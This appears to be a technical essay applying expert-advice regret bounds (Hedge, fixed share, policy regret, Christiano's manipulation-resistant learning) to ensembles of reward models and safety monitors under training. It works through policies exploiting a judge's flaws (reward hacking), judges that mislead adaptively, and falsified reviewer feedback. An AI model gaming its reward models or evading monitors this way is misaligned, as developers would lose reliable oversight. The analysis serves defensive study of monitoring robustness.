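# Regret guarantees from expert advice, applied to ensembles of reward models and monitors under optimisation

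## The expert-advice theorem and what it assumes about judges

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in the mathematical theory of machine learning. A forecaster makes a long series of predictions and hears from several advisers before each one, without knowing in advance which to trust. The outcome then shows how far off each adviser was. From about 1990, researchers developed simple rules for weighting the advisers by their past accuracy, and proved that a forecaster who follows such a rule ends up with a total error close to the best adviser's. The result holds for every possible sequence of events, including one that an adversary has arranged.

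Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They train and supervise language models using other models that score or flag outputs. Each of these scoring models has faults, so developers often combine several, hoping the combination will be more reliable than any single one. The theorem seems to offer such a combination, but its assumptions matter here because training changes a language model until its outputs do well with whatever combination is scoring them, whereas a forecaster's predictions don't affect the weather.

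### Reward models, monitors and training

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit the model so that the preferred answer tends to score higher. They use these scores in place of human judgments, which are too expensive to collect millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the *policy*) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

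Developers also give general language models written instructions to grade answers, and they run safety monitors that read what another model writes or does and flag whatever looks dangerous. All of these are *judges*, meaning models that score or flag another model's output. An *aggregate* is a single score or verdict that combines the outputs of several judges, for instance by averaging their scores.

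A judge can also steer outputs without any change to the policy's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the user gets only the top one. With n = 1 the judge has no influence, and as n grows the selected answer depends more on what the judge rewards.

A judge's score is a proxy for *true quality*, which is what the judge is supposed to measure, and some answers score well because of a fault in the judge. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates long answers. This hardly matters on ordinary text, but it becomes a serious problem with enough training, because padding is an easy way to raise the score. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

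Developers usually limit optimisation against the judge with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. Training then maximises the average score minus λ × KL(π‖π₀), where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started as, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. A large λ keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the judge was reasonably accurate, but it does not make the judge more accurate.

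Another defence is to average the scores of several judges. If one of four reward models overrates padding and the other three do not, padding raises the average by only a quarter as much as it raises that model's score. The expert-advice theorem might offer a way to reduce this effect further, because it could let developers shift weight away from the faulty judge without knowing beforehand which one it is.

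### The protocol and the meaning of regret

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe the problem as a repeated game between a forecaster, here the learner, and an environment. There are N experts, which may be people, formulas or programs, and T rounds. Each round runs as follows:

1. The experts announce their advice.
2. The learner combines the advice into a prediction of its own.
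3. The environment reveals the outcome.
4. The learner and every expert take a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible).

The learner sees all N losses every time, including those of experts it had given almost no weight.

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) measures the learner's loss against that of the best expert, because in the worst case no method beats random guessing. Fair coin tosses, for example, can't be predicted. If H is the learner's total loss over T rounds and B is the smallest total loss of any single expert, the *regret* is H − B. Nobody knows which expert will have the smallest loss until the last round is over. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

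### From striking experts out to Hedge

In the simplest case, all advice is yes or no and one expert never errs. A learner using the halving algorithm follows the majority of the remaining experts and removes every expert who gets a round wrong. Each mistake by the learner removes at least half of the remaining experts, so with N experts the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or two if there are four experts. The algorithm fails once every expert has made a mistake, because no experts remain.

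Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, fixed this by reducing the weight of an expert who errs instead of removing the expert, as the older rule did. Without assuming anything about probabilities, they proved that if some expert among N makes at most m mistakes, the weighted vote makes at most a constant times (log N + m). The constant is about 2.41 when each mistake halves an expert's weight. With four experts, if the best is wrong 1,000 times, the vote could still be wrong up to about 2,414 times. This guarantee is poor because the learner must answer yes or no even when the weights split almost evenly. Littlestone and Warmuth also analysed a version that predicts at random in proportion to the weights. Its long-run mistake rate can be made as close as desired to the best expert's.

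Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1 and called it Hedge. Their opening example is a gambler who lets his luckier friends place his bets and divides his money among them according to their results. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces the algorithm to Vovk's 1990 work and to Littlestone and Warmuth.

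Hedge works like this. Every expert starts with weight 1. In round t the learner gives expert i the share

pᵢ(t) = wᵢ(t) / W(t),

where wᵢ(t) is the expert's current weight and W(t) the sum of all the weights. The learner's loss in that round is the weighted average of the experts' losses, h(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) ℓᵢ(t). Once the losses ℓᵢ(t) are in, the weights shrink:

wᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ(t) × exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)).

The positive number η is the learning rate. An expert with zero loss keeps its weight, and an expert whose losses so far add up to Lᵢ has weight exp(−ηLᵢ), regardless of their order.

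### The theorem and its proof

For every sequence of losses between 0 and 1,

H − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this by tracking the logarithm of the total weight from the first round to the last. They bound its change from below using the best expert, bound it from above using the learner's losses, and compare the two.

*The bound from below.* At the start W(1) = N. After T rounds the best expert alone has weight exp(−ηB), and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Hence

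ln W(T+1) − ln W(1) ≥ −ηB − ln N.

*The bound from above.* In a single round the total changes by the factor

W(t+1) / W(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) exp(−η ℓᵢ(t)).

The right-hand side is the average of exp(−ηX), where X is a quantity that takes the value ℓᵢ(t) with probability pᵢ(t). An inequality due to Hoeffding covers such averages: if X always lies between 0 and 1, then

ln(average of exp(−ηX)) ≤ −η × (average of X) + η²/8.

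To see why, let f(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(sX). Then f(0) = 0, and the slope of f at zero is the average of X. The second derivative f″(s) is the variance of X under reweighted probabilities. A quantity confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4, which it reaches when half the probability is at each end. Taylor's theorem at s = −η then gives a remainder of at most ½ × ¼ × η² = η²/8.

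The average of X is just the learner's loss h(t). So the logarithm of the total weight changes in round t by at most −ηh(t) + η²/8, and over all the rounds

ln W(T+1) − ln W(1) ≤ −ηH + η²T/8.

Together, the two bounds give −ηB − ln N ≤ −ηH + η²T/8. Moving the H and B terms to one side and dividing by η gives the theorem.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. With a very small η the weights hardly move and the learner is slow to find the good expert, which makes (ln N)/η large. With a large η the learner overreacts to each round, and ηT/8 grows. The sum is smallest where the terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and there the bound becomes

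H − B ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

The proof bounds the average of the experts' losses, but a developer who averages four judges' scores wants to know the loss of the averaged score. If the loss is convex, as the distance between score and outcome is, the loss of the average is never more than the average of the losses, so the bound also holds for the averaged score. It does not carry over to an aggregate that turns the weighted scores into a yes or no.

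### What the bound amounts to

With N = 4 experts and T = 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.033, so one complete error reduces an expert's weight by about 3%. An expert with 100 more errors than another has about one twenty-eighth of the other's weight. The regret bound is about 83, or 0.008 per round. If the best of the four is wrong 1,000 times, Hedge's total loss is at most about 1,083.

The number of experts has little effect on the bound, which grows with the square root of that number's logarithm. Eight experts raise the bound to 102, and a thousand raise it only to 186. The number of rounds matters much more. With four experts and only 100 rounds, the bound is about 8, or 0.08 a round, which is too coarse to be useful if the experts' error rates differ by a few percentage points.

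This choice of η assumes that the learner knows T. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a learner that does not know T can decrease η over the rounds, which roughly doubles the bound, to about 167 in the example. If the learner knows beforehand that some expert's total loss will be at most 100, Freund and Schapire give a much smaller bound of √(2 × 100 × ln 4) + ln 4, or about 18.

Freund and Schapire also allow unequal starting weights. If expert i starts with a share q of the total weight, ln(1/q) replaces ln N in the regret bound against that expert. If one of the four judges starts with half the weight and the others with a sixth each, and η stays at 0.033, the regret is at most about 62 against the favoured judge and 95 against each of the others. A developer with good reason to trust one judge can therefore give it more starting weight, and the regret bound increases only a little if that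 trust is misplaced.

### The matching lower bound

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve approaches √((T/2) ln N) as N and T grow.

Their argument uses coin tosses. Every outcome is a fair toss, and so is each expert's advice. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2, as does each expert, but the experts' totals scatter around T/2 with a standard deviation of √T/2. For large N, the luckiest of N experts will probably have a loss about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean, which again gives a gap of about √((T/2) ln N). All the regret in this example comes from comparing the learner with an expert who was merely lucky. In *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues similarly observe that a lower bound of this order holds even when the losses come from a known random process, so a less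 adversarial environment does not by itself remove it.

For small panels the exact optimum is somewhat lower, though explicit values are known only for up to five experts. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) lists the four-expert constant as π/(4√2) for a version of the game that stops at a random time. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) gives the factor 2/√π that converts this constant to the version with a fixed number of rounds. For T = 10,000, the optimal regret is about 63, so Hedge's guarantee of 83 is about a third above the best that any algorithm could guarantee with four experts.

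The environment that forces this optimum for four experts ranks them by their record so far, then tosses a coin to decide whether the first and third or the second and fourth are right. This requires no knowledge of any particular expert's weaknesses. Calder and Drenska prove that with six or more experts, no fixed rule of this kind is best in every situation.

### An opponent who can see the weights

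The proof makes no assumptions about how the losses are generated. Each line is an inequality that holds for any losses between 0 and 1, and the only probabilities in it are the learner's own weights. The rounds need not be independent, and future losses need not resemble past ones. Freund and Schapire say explicitly that the environment may choose the losses after seeing the learner's current weights. Hedge's weights are a fixed function of past losses, so an opponent who has seen those losses could calculate them anyway.

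Such an opponent does little damage because, to keep adding to the learner's loss, it must keep giving losses to whichever expert the learner relies on, which eventually raises the best expert's total as well. Suppose that in every round it gives a loss of 1 to whichever of four experts has the most weight and 0 to the rest. That expert then loses weight and another takes the lead, so the opponent must give the next loss to the new leader. Over 10,000 rounds, each expert's total loss is 2,500. Hedge's is about 2,531, so its regret is about 31, well inside the bound of 83.

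The learner can instead follow a single expert in each round, drawn at random with probabilities equal to the weights. The draw has to be random. If two experts always disagree and the learner picks between them by a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make the learner wrong in all T rounds, even though one of the experts is wrong in at most half of them.

The guarantee holds again when the learner draws an expert at random, provided the opponent settles each outcome before seeing the current draw (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi). The opponent may still know the current probabilities and react to every past draw. The learner's expected losses, summed over the rounds, then obey the same bound as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, chance adds no more than √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) to the loss the learner actually suffers. For T = 10,000 and 99% confidence this extra term is about 152, so the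 regret could reach 235. In this example, the random draws add more to the bound than not knowing which expert is best. A developer who can run all the judges on every output therefore has good reason to average them instead of drawing one at random.

### Judges in place of experts

Reading "judge" for "expert" is an inference from the form of the theorem, since Freund and Schapire were not writing about reward models. In this reading, a round is one output of the policy, and the advice is the judges' scores for that output. The outcome is a *checked outcome*, meaning the output's true quality as established by a trusted source, such as a careful human reviewer or a test that settles the question. A judge's loss is the gap between its score and the checked outcome.

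Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use this measure for weather forecasts. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry. The measure applies directly to safety monitors. If a monitor puts the chance of harm at 0.1 and an investigation later finds that the action was harmful, the monitor has a loss of 0.9.

A reward model's raw scores have no fixed scale, so they need to be converted before a loss can be computed. Developers usually fit reward models so that the difference between two answers' scores translates into a probability that the first answer is better. The checked outcome is which answer really is better, and the loss is the probability that the reward model gave to the other one. In every case the loss measures the judge's error, so the theorem doesn't cover a rule that moves weight according to the scores themselves.

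Under this translation, with four judges and 10,000 checked outputs, the aggregate's total error exceeds that of the best judge by at most 83, as calculated above. The same formula can be solved for the number of checked outputs a developer needs. With four judges, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.01 per output takes about 6,900 checked outputs.

Most panels of reward models in practice use fixed, equal weights, and Hedge does not always do better. Even-Dar and colleagues give an example with two experts who take turns at being right. Both finish with a loss of T/2, and so does their plain average. Hedge does worse, because after each odd round it gives slightly more weight to the expert who is about to be wrong. At T = 10,000, with η set as above, the excess is about 29 errors, which is small and within the bound but comes entirely from adapting the weights.

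Newer algorithms can nearly remove the regret against a chosen baseline, such as equal weights. The one proposed by Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, keeps this regret to order (log T)². Against the best expert, it matches Hedge's rate up to logarithmic factors, provided the environment does not react too strongly to the learner's past actions.

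How much of this protection reaches a panel of judges turns on four conditions, each of which has a definite place in the mathematics.

1. A trusted source checks the outcomes. The update multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), and without a checked outcome there is no loss to put into the formula. Work on very hostile settings still keeps this condition. In the game that Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, analyses, an adversary picks the input and its label and then distorts what the learner sees, yet after each prediction it has to reveal the original input and the true label. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) relaxes the condition by letting the learner, with language models as its experts, get feedback in only some of the rounds.

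2. Losses stay within a fixed range. The step from Hoeffding's inequality uses the fact that no loss exceeds 1. If losses can reach M, the developer can divide them all by M and run Hedge as before, but the bound on the original scale is then M times as large. At M = 1,000 the 83 becomes 83,000. For a mistake so grave that no amount of later accuracy makes up for it, no useful M exists.

3. The comparator is the best single judge on the sequence that occurred. The guarantee is relative, so it is worth as much as that judge. If all four judges miss the same fault in an output, the best judge misses it too, and the regret for that round is zero. The words "that occurred" matter as well. B is the best judge's total error on the outputs that the policy produced while it trained against the aggregate. Had developers used that one judge throughout, the policy would have produced different outputs.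 A comparison with that other history calls for a different quantity, *policy regret*, which, as Hu and colleagues note, can grow in proportion to T against an opponent free to react in any way it likes.

4. Only the total matters. The 83 extra errors may lie scattered thinly over 10,000 outputs, or they may come in one unbroken run. They may also fall on the few outputs where an error does the most harm, since the theorem counts every unit of loss alike. Nor is 83 a limit on how often the aggregate goes wrong where the best judge was right. It limits the difference between two sums, and the aggregate can fail on many outputs that the best judge got right so long as it makes up the difference on others.

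## One judge is exploited while outcomes are still checked

Hedge penalises a judge for its errors, whatever caused them. It treats a reward model whose weak point the policy has just found in the same way as an adviser that was always unreliable. The method should therefore work best when a trusted source checks every output, because each exploited error then counts against the judge that made it.

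The examples below use four judges, A to D, and 10,000 checked outputs, with η = 0.033 as before. The policy exploits only A, and the judges' losses are fixed in advance. A policy whose exploitation depends on the weights is a harder case.

### A judge that fails from the start

Suppose A has a loss of 1 on every output and the other three have a loss of 0.05. After t outputs, A's weight is exp(−0.95ηt) times that of any other judge, so its share of the total is

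exp(−0.95ηt) / (3 + exp(−0.95ηt)).

Judge A's share of the weight starts at 25%, falls to about 6% after 50 outputs and is 1.4% after 100. On each output, the aggregate's loss exceeds a good judge's by 0.95 times A's share. Over the whole run, this excess adds up to about (1/η) ln(4/3), or 9. The best judge loses 500 in total and Hedge about 509, while equal weights would lose 2,875.

The result does not depend on the gap of 0.95. If A were only 0.1 worse than the others on each output, Hedge would take nearly ten times as long to reduce its weight, but each output would add correspondingly less to the excess, and the total would again be about 9. The number of bad judges matters more. If the policy exploited three of the four from the start, the excess would be (1/η) ln 4, or about 42.

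### A judge with a good record

Now suppose that A has zero loss on the first 5,000 outputs, while the others lose 0.1 on each. The policy then finds a flaw in A and exploits it on every remaining output, so A's loss rises to 1 per output while the others' stays at 0.1.

Over the whole run, A loses 5,000 and each of the other judges loses 1,000, so the best fixed judge loses 1,000. Hedge loses about 1,009, so its regret is again about 9, far below the theorem's bound of 83. But a developer who switched from A to any other judge halfway through would have lost only 500.

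Most of the difference comes from the outputs just after the change. By output 5,000, A's cumulative loss is 500 lower than each other judge's, and the other three together hold less than 0.00002% of the weight. Each exploited output reduces A's lead by 0.9. After 400 of them, A still has 97% of the weight, and its share stays at or above half until output 519 of the second phase. For most of that time, the aggregate is wrong almost every time A is.

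A longer good record makes the delay longer. If A were perfect for 9,000 outputs and failed on the last 1,000, it would keep most of the weight for about 963 of them. Hedge would lose about 1,000 in total, while switching judges at the right moment would have lost 100.

The regret stays small because relying on A helped Hedge in the first half almost as much as it hurt in the second. In the first half, the aggregate loses about 42 while B, C and D each lose 500, a difference of 458. In the second half, it loses 467 more than each of them, which leaves a regret of 9. The regret is 9 in both scripts because Hedge's total loss is very nearly −(1/η) times the logarithm of the judges' average final weight, and the final weights depend only on total losses, not on when A's errors happened. In both scripts, three judges tie for the best total and A ends with almost no weight.

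A larger learning rate does not shorten the delay, because it magnifies A's accumulated credit as well as the penalty for each exploited error. With η = 0.102, about three times the original rate, Hedge still loses about 1,003, and A keeps most of the weight for 544 outputs instead of 519.

### Fixed share

*Shifting regret* compares the learner with a well-timed switch between judges. It is the learner's total loss minus that of a sequence of judges that may change a limited number of times. In the example just given, Hedge's shifting regret with one change allowed is about 509.

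*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) gives algorithms that keep this quantity small. The paper compares the learner with the best division of the sequence into segments, each with its own best expert. For k changes of expert in a sequence of length T, the bound on the extra loss is of order k log N + k log(T/k). The learner does not need to know where the changes fall.

Their fixed-share algorithm adds one step to Hedge. Let vᵢ be judge i's share of the weight after the usual update for the latest loss. The share for the next output is then

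pᵢ = (1 − α) vᵢ + α/N,

where α is a small number between 0 and 1. Every judge gives up a fraction α of its share, and all N judges divide the proceeds equally. In the original form, set out in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), each expert gives only to the others, which amounts to the same thing with a rescaled α. At α = 0 the rule is ordinary Hedge and at α = 1 it is a fixed mixture, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out.

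No judge's share can now fall below α/N. With α = 0.0001 and four judges, this minimum is only 0.0025%, but a judge can still recover from it because its weight grows exponentially once it starts to do better than the leader.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a general bound. Applied to a comparator that changes judge k times, it becomes

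shifting regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8 + (k/η) ln(N/α) + ((T − 1 − k)/η) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first two terms are those of the Hedge theorem. The proof starts from the same inequality of Hoeffding's, which for any judge i can be rearranged as

h(t) ≤ ℓᵢ(t) + (1/η) ln(vᵢ(t+1)/pᵢ(t)) + η/8.

We sum this over the rounds, taking i in each round to be the comparator's current judge. While the comparator stays with one judge, most of the logarithms cancel between neighbouring rounds, leaving only the effect of sharing. Sharing multiplies a judge's share by at least 1 − α, so it adds at most ln(1/(1 − α)) per round. When the comparator moves to a new judge, that judge has a share of at least α/N, so the move adds at most ln(N/α). The starting share of 1/N adds ln N.

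For one change in 10,000 outputs, the best α is about 1/10,000. The bound is then 431 at the original learning rate. Raising η to 0.102, which minimises the bound, lowers it to 255. The table shows each rule's approximate loss in the example and in a run where A stays perfect to the end.

| Rule | Total loss if A fails after 5,000 outputs | Exploited outputs before A's share falls below half | Total loss if A stays perfect |
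|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2,000 | never above a quarter | 750 |
| Hedge, η = 0.033 | 1,009 | 519 | 42 |
| Hedge, η = 0.102 | 1,003 | 544 | 14 |
| Fixed share, η = 0.033, α = 0.0001 | 667 | 120 | 63 |
| Fixed share, η = 0.102, α = 0.0001 | 566 | 50 | 21 |

With the larger learning rate, fixed share comes within 66 of the perfectly timed switch because the sharing step keeps about 0.7% of the weight on B, C and D throughout A's good period. They therefore need only about 50 outputs to overtake A.

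The bound rises with the number of changes. If the policy keeps finding new flaws and the best judge changes ten times, the tuned bound is about 690. With a hundred changes it is about 1,870, or 0.19 per output, which is too loose to be much use to a developer whose judges have error rates of 5 or 10%.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues show that fixed share, with suitable α and η, also limits regret over any window of up to τ rounds to √((τ/2) ln(eNτ)). For four judges and a window of 1,000 outputs, that limit is about 68. Hedge loses 467 more than the best judge over the 1,000 outputs after A fails. For a developer worried about a long unbroken run of errors, this guarantee is much more useful than one on total regret.

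### What fixed share costs when no judge fails

Sharing takes weight from the best judge after every output, even when nothing is wrong with that judge. At the original learning rate, this raises the loss in the table's last column from 42 to 63. Sharing also weakens the guarantee, raising the bound against the best single judge from 83 to about 113, or to about 151 with η = 0.102. The larger learning rate looks better in every fixed-share entry of the table only because the scripted losses contain no noise for a fast learner to overreact to.

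The loss added by sharing depends heavily on α. A developer who expects frequent exploitation might set α to 0.01 and keep η at 0.033. In a run where A is always perfect, the sharing step then removes weight from A about as fast as A's good performance adds it, and A's weight settles at roughly 32% of the total. The aggregate loses about 680 over 10,000 outputs, not much less than the 750 it would lose with equal weights.

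Choosing α well requires some idea of how often the best judge will change. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) removes this requirement by using a sharing rate of 1/t in round t, so the learner shares a lot at first and less later. Its bound holds for every number of rounds and changes, needs no extra computation, and is close to the bound for a tuned α when changes are rare. But even if the best judge never changes, the sharing adds (ln T)/η to the bound. In the running example this is about 277, compared with about 30 for a constant rate of 0.0001.

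### A judge that misleads on purpose

So far, judge A has failed on a schedule. An opponent who fully controls a judge could time the judge's errors to do the most damage. Ashkezari notes that the regret guarantee still holds, even for experts that adapt to the adversary.

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner with two experts. One is honest and is right with a fixed probability μ. The other is malicious, knows the true outcome in advance and tries to maximise the learner's loss. If the malicious expert must commit to all its predictions before the start, lying every time is close to the best it can do over a long run. This corresponds to a judge that fails from the start and whose weight soon vanishes.

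*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that, in the same game, a malicious expert that can adapt does better. This expert lies when it has half the weight. If the honest expert is right in that round, the liar's weight drops by one step. The liar then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the lost weight. It can repeat this indefinitely. With a constant learning rate, the learner's average loss stays permanently above the honest expert's error rate of 1 − μ, and the paper concludes that the algorithm cannot resist malicious experts.

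The size of the effect depends on the learning rate. An honest expert that is right 95% of the time loses about 500 in 10,000 rounds. The formula from Bayraktar and colleagues gives this strategy an extra loss of about 79 if each mistake halves an expert's weight, and about 4 at η = 0.033. A cleverer strategy could cause more loss, but the Hedge theorem caps the expected excess for two experts at about 62 at that rate. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t brings the average loss back to 1 − μ in the long run. Their negative result is therefore a reason to set the learning rate carefully, and a malicious judge poses little danger to total loss while someone checks the outcomes.

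### When the feedback can be false

The danger is greater if an opponent can falsify the checks. Suppose 100 reviewers check 100 outputs each, and five of the reviewers are dishonest. On the 9,500 outputs that honest reviewers check, judge A's loss is on average 0.04 lower than D's, which gives A a lead of 380. On the other 500 outputs, the dishonest reviewers report a loss of 1 for A and 0 for D. This puts D ahead by 120 in the reported totals, and Hedge ends up giving D more weight than A.

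Paul Christiano's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), addresses this problem for online services that learn from user reviews. A merchant who pays for good reviews can get a recommendation system to promote it, and the system will be working as designed, since the reported scores are high. The thesis models this as a game in which each decision is for one user, whose identity is available to the learner, and that user then reports the losses. An unknown set H of users reports honestly, and the rest may report anything and may coordinate.

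An algorithm is *manipulation-resistant* if the total loss of the users in H is nearly as low as if they had all followed the single best expert for their group. The comparison excludes losses reported by anyone else, because a manipulator can report any loss. The guarantee holds for every H at once, so the algorithm does not need to identify the honest users.

The algorithm lets experts abstain from some decisions. If each expert could abstain whenever a dishonest user was reporting, false reports would do no harm. Since nobody knows which users are dishonest, the algorithm gives each expert a separate learner, which estimates from past reports how much the expert should take part in decisions for each user. The learner's objective is to make the expert's weight grow as fast as possible. A standard argument then shows that no expert can do much better than the overall learner on the decisions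 that expert takes part in, and therefore that no expert can do much better on the decisions for H.

With k decisions per user and a fraction m of manipulative users, the extra regret per user under Christiano's algorithm is roughly √(km), up to a constant factor. For the example's 100 reviewers, this is about 2.2 each, or 224 in all. For ordinary Hedge, the best general bound on the honest reviewers' outputs is 83 plus the 500 false reports. Since the thesis does not give the constant, these figures do not show which method is better at this scale. However, Christiano's bound grows more slowly with the number of decisions, which favours his algorithm on long runs. If every reviewer checked a hundred times as many outputs, the allowance for false reports under Hedge would grow a hundredfold, to 50,000, while Christiano's bound would grow only tenfold.

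Christiano describes the loss as depending on the number of malicious users, not the amount of malicious data. In *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Cutkosky (2025) assume nothing about who corrupts the feedback or why, and their regret bound grows in direct proportion to the total corruption. Christiano can do better partly because the learner knows who sent each report, and partly because losses on dishonest users' decisions do not count.

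An earlier paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014), bounds the damage from each dishonest user in a related game, where users decide whether to interact with each other or with items such as films and restaurants. If payoffs lie between −ρ and ρ, each additional dishonest user adds at most a constant times ρk^(2/3) to the regret over the first k interactions per user. Christiano also proves that no protocol can get below the order of ρ√k, because honest users need that much experience to tell a manipulator from someone who has been unlucky. For k = 1,000, the two expressions are 100ρ and about 32ρ, before constants. In a later version with the same title, Christiano (2016) stresses that the guarantee holds even when a large majority of users are malicious.

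These results share two assumptions:

- Each report comes from a user with a verifiable identity. An attacker who can create new identities can multiply the damage. The thesis suggests entry fees as a possible answer but leaves the question open.
- The honest users' reports are true. The theorem protects the losses they report, so if honest users are all mistaken in the same way, it protects the mistake.

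The √(km) bound also requires the learner to observe every expert's loss after each decision. The game with films and restaurants does not require this, since a user there sees a payoff only after choosing to interact. But Christiano proves that if a learner with experts observes only the loss of the option it picked, and each expert corresponds to one option, pooling reports can be almost useless until each user has made about as many attempts as there are options. When outputs are checked, the learner does observe every loss, because it can compute them all from one true answer.

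### Exploited judges and dishonest users

A developer who has no trusted source and uses the judges' own scores as feedback might be inclined to treat the judges as Christiano's users, and a reward model that the policy has learned to exploit as a dishonest user. This doesn't require the reward model to have any intent, because Christiano's proofs allow any behaviour from users outside H, and the 2014 paper refers to "malicious or incompetent" users. If a reward model gives high scores to padding because the policy has found that flaw, the proofs treat it the same way as a paid reviewer.

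The analogy fails because the two settings differ in who bears the losses. In Christiano's game, each decision is made for one user, so a bad decision made for a dishonest user harms nobody the theorem is meant to protect. One algorithm can also serve every group at once, even groups that want opposite things, because it can treat them differently. Four judges that score the same output share a single policy update, so if A rewards padding while B, C and D penalise it, the developer has to choose between them. The guarantee doesn't help with that choice, because it holds equally for the group {A} and the group {B, C, D}.

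A developer could imitate the original game by assigning each output to one judge, with, say, 2,500 per judge. The guarantee would then cover the 7,500 outputs that went to sound judges but not the 2,500 that went to A, even though all 10,000 would train the same policy.

Another difficulty is that a judge may fail partway through. Christiano's H is a fixed set of users who are honest throughout. Suppose a judge scores well for 5,000 outputs and badly for the next 5,000. If the developer includes it in H, the theorem treats its false scores as the truth. If not, its 5,000 good scores are left out of the comparison. The developer could split the judge into an "early" user and a "late" user, or into one user per subject, but would have to know in advance roughly where to split it. This problem would come up often, because a reward model that is accurate on code and exploitable on essays is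 much more common than one that is wrong about everything.

Christiano's model fits the people who check the outputs much better than it fits the judges. Each report comes from an identifiable reviewer, and a careless or bribed reviewer may well be unreliable in all their reports. The judges are then the experts, and the algorithm learns which judge to trust from reviewers it does not fully trust. If the developer also knows how reviewers are connected, such as which ones came through the same contractor, the thesis gives a tighter bound. This bound replaces m with the fraction of honest reviewers' connections that lead to dishonest reviewers. With enough connections per reviewer, it can be useful even when each person checks only one output.

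## A policy that reacts to the weights

During training, the policy's outputs depend on the judges' weights. If a developer moves weight from judge A to judge D, the next updates make the policy more likely to give answers that D scores highly, so different outputs reach the checker. The expert-advice theorem still holds, so with four judges and 10,000 checked outputs Hedge's regret is at most 83, but this figure no longer bounds how much better a single judge would have done.

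### What regret compares

Suppose D has little weight throughout a run, and its errors on the run's outputs add up to 900. Regret uses this total, even though the outputs came from a policy trained mostly against A, B and C. If D had been the only judge, the policy might have found D's own flaws, and D's errors might have added up to 5,000. The total might also have been only 200, if the strange text that the other judges encouraged had never appeared.

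Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe this comparison as one in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes others. No learner could be in that position. They add that a learner can lower its regret by making the fixed options it is compared with look worse. Suppose that after one choice the opponent always gives every option a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps making this choice then has a loss of 1 every round, but so does every fixed option, so its regret stops growing. A panel of judges would have the same problem if its weights steered the policy towards text that all the judges misread.

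### Policy regret

To fix the comparison, we can write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), a function of all the learner's choices so far. Ordinary regret is the learner's total loss minus the smallest value, over all fixed options y, of

Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

Policy regret replaces this with the smallest value of

Σₜ fₜ(y, y, …, y),

which is the loss the learner would have had by choosing y from the start. ("Policy" here means the learner's strategy, not the model in training.) If the learner chooses at random, both definitions use its expected loss. For an aggregate, each choice is a set of weights, and y puts all the weight on one judge. The two quantities are equal when the environment does not react to past choices.

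Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Their proof uses an option y that has a positive probability p of being the learner's first choice. The opponent gives no loss in round 1. From round 2 on, it gives every option a loss of 1 if the learner chose y first, and 0 otherwise.

The learner's expected loss is then p(T − 1), while always choosing some other option would have had zero loss. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret is zero because all the options have the same loss in each round. With four judges, at least one has a first-round probability of 1/4 or more, so the opponent can force a policy regret of about 2,500 in 10,000 rounds. A training run could come close to this if the first updates produced a behaviour in the policy that fooled every judge and later updates did not remove it.

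Their other example concerns EXP3, a relative of Hedge for *bandit* problems, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked. The opponent runs its own copy of EXP3 on the learner's past choices and losses, and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that the copy gives it. If the learner uses EXP3, more likely options have higher losses, so the probabilities even out. With four options, the learner ends up losing about 0.25 per round, or roughly 2,500 in total. But if the learner always chose A, the opponent's copy would record losses only for A, so A's probability, and therefore its loss, would fall towards zero.

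### When the policy exploits the heaviest judge

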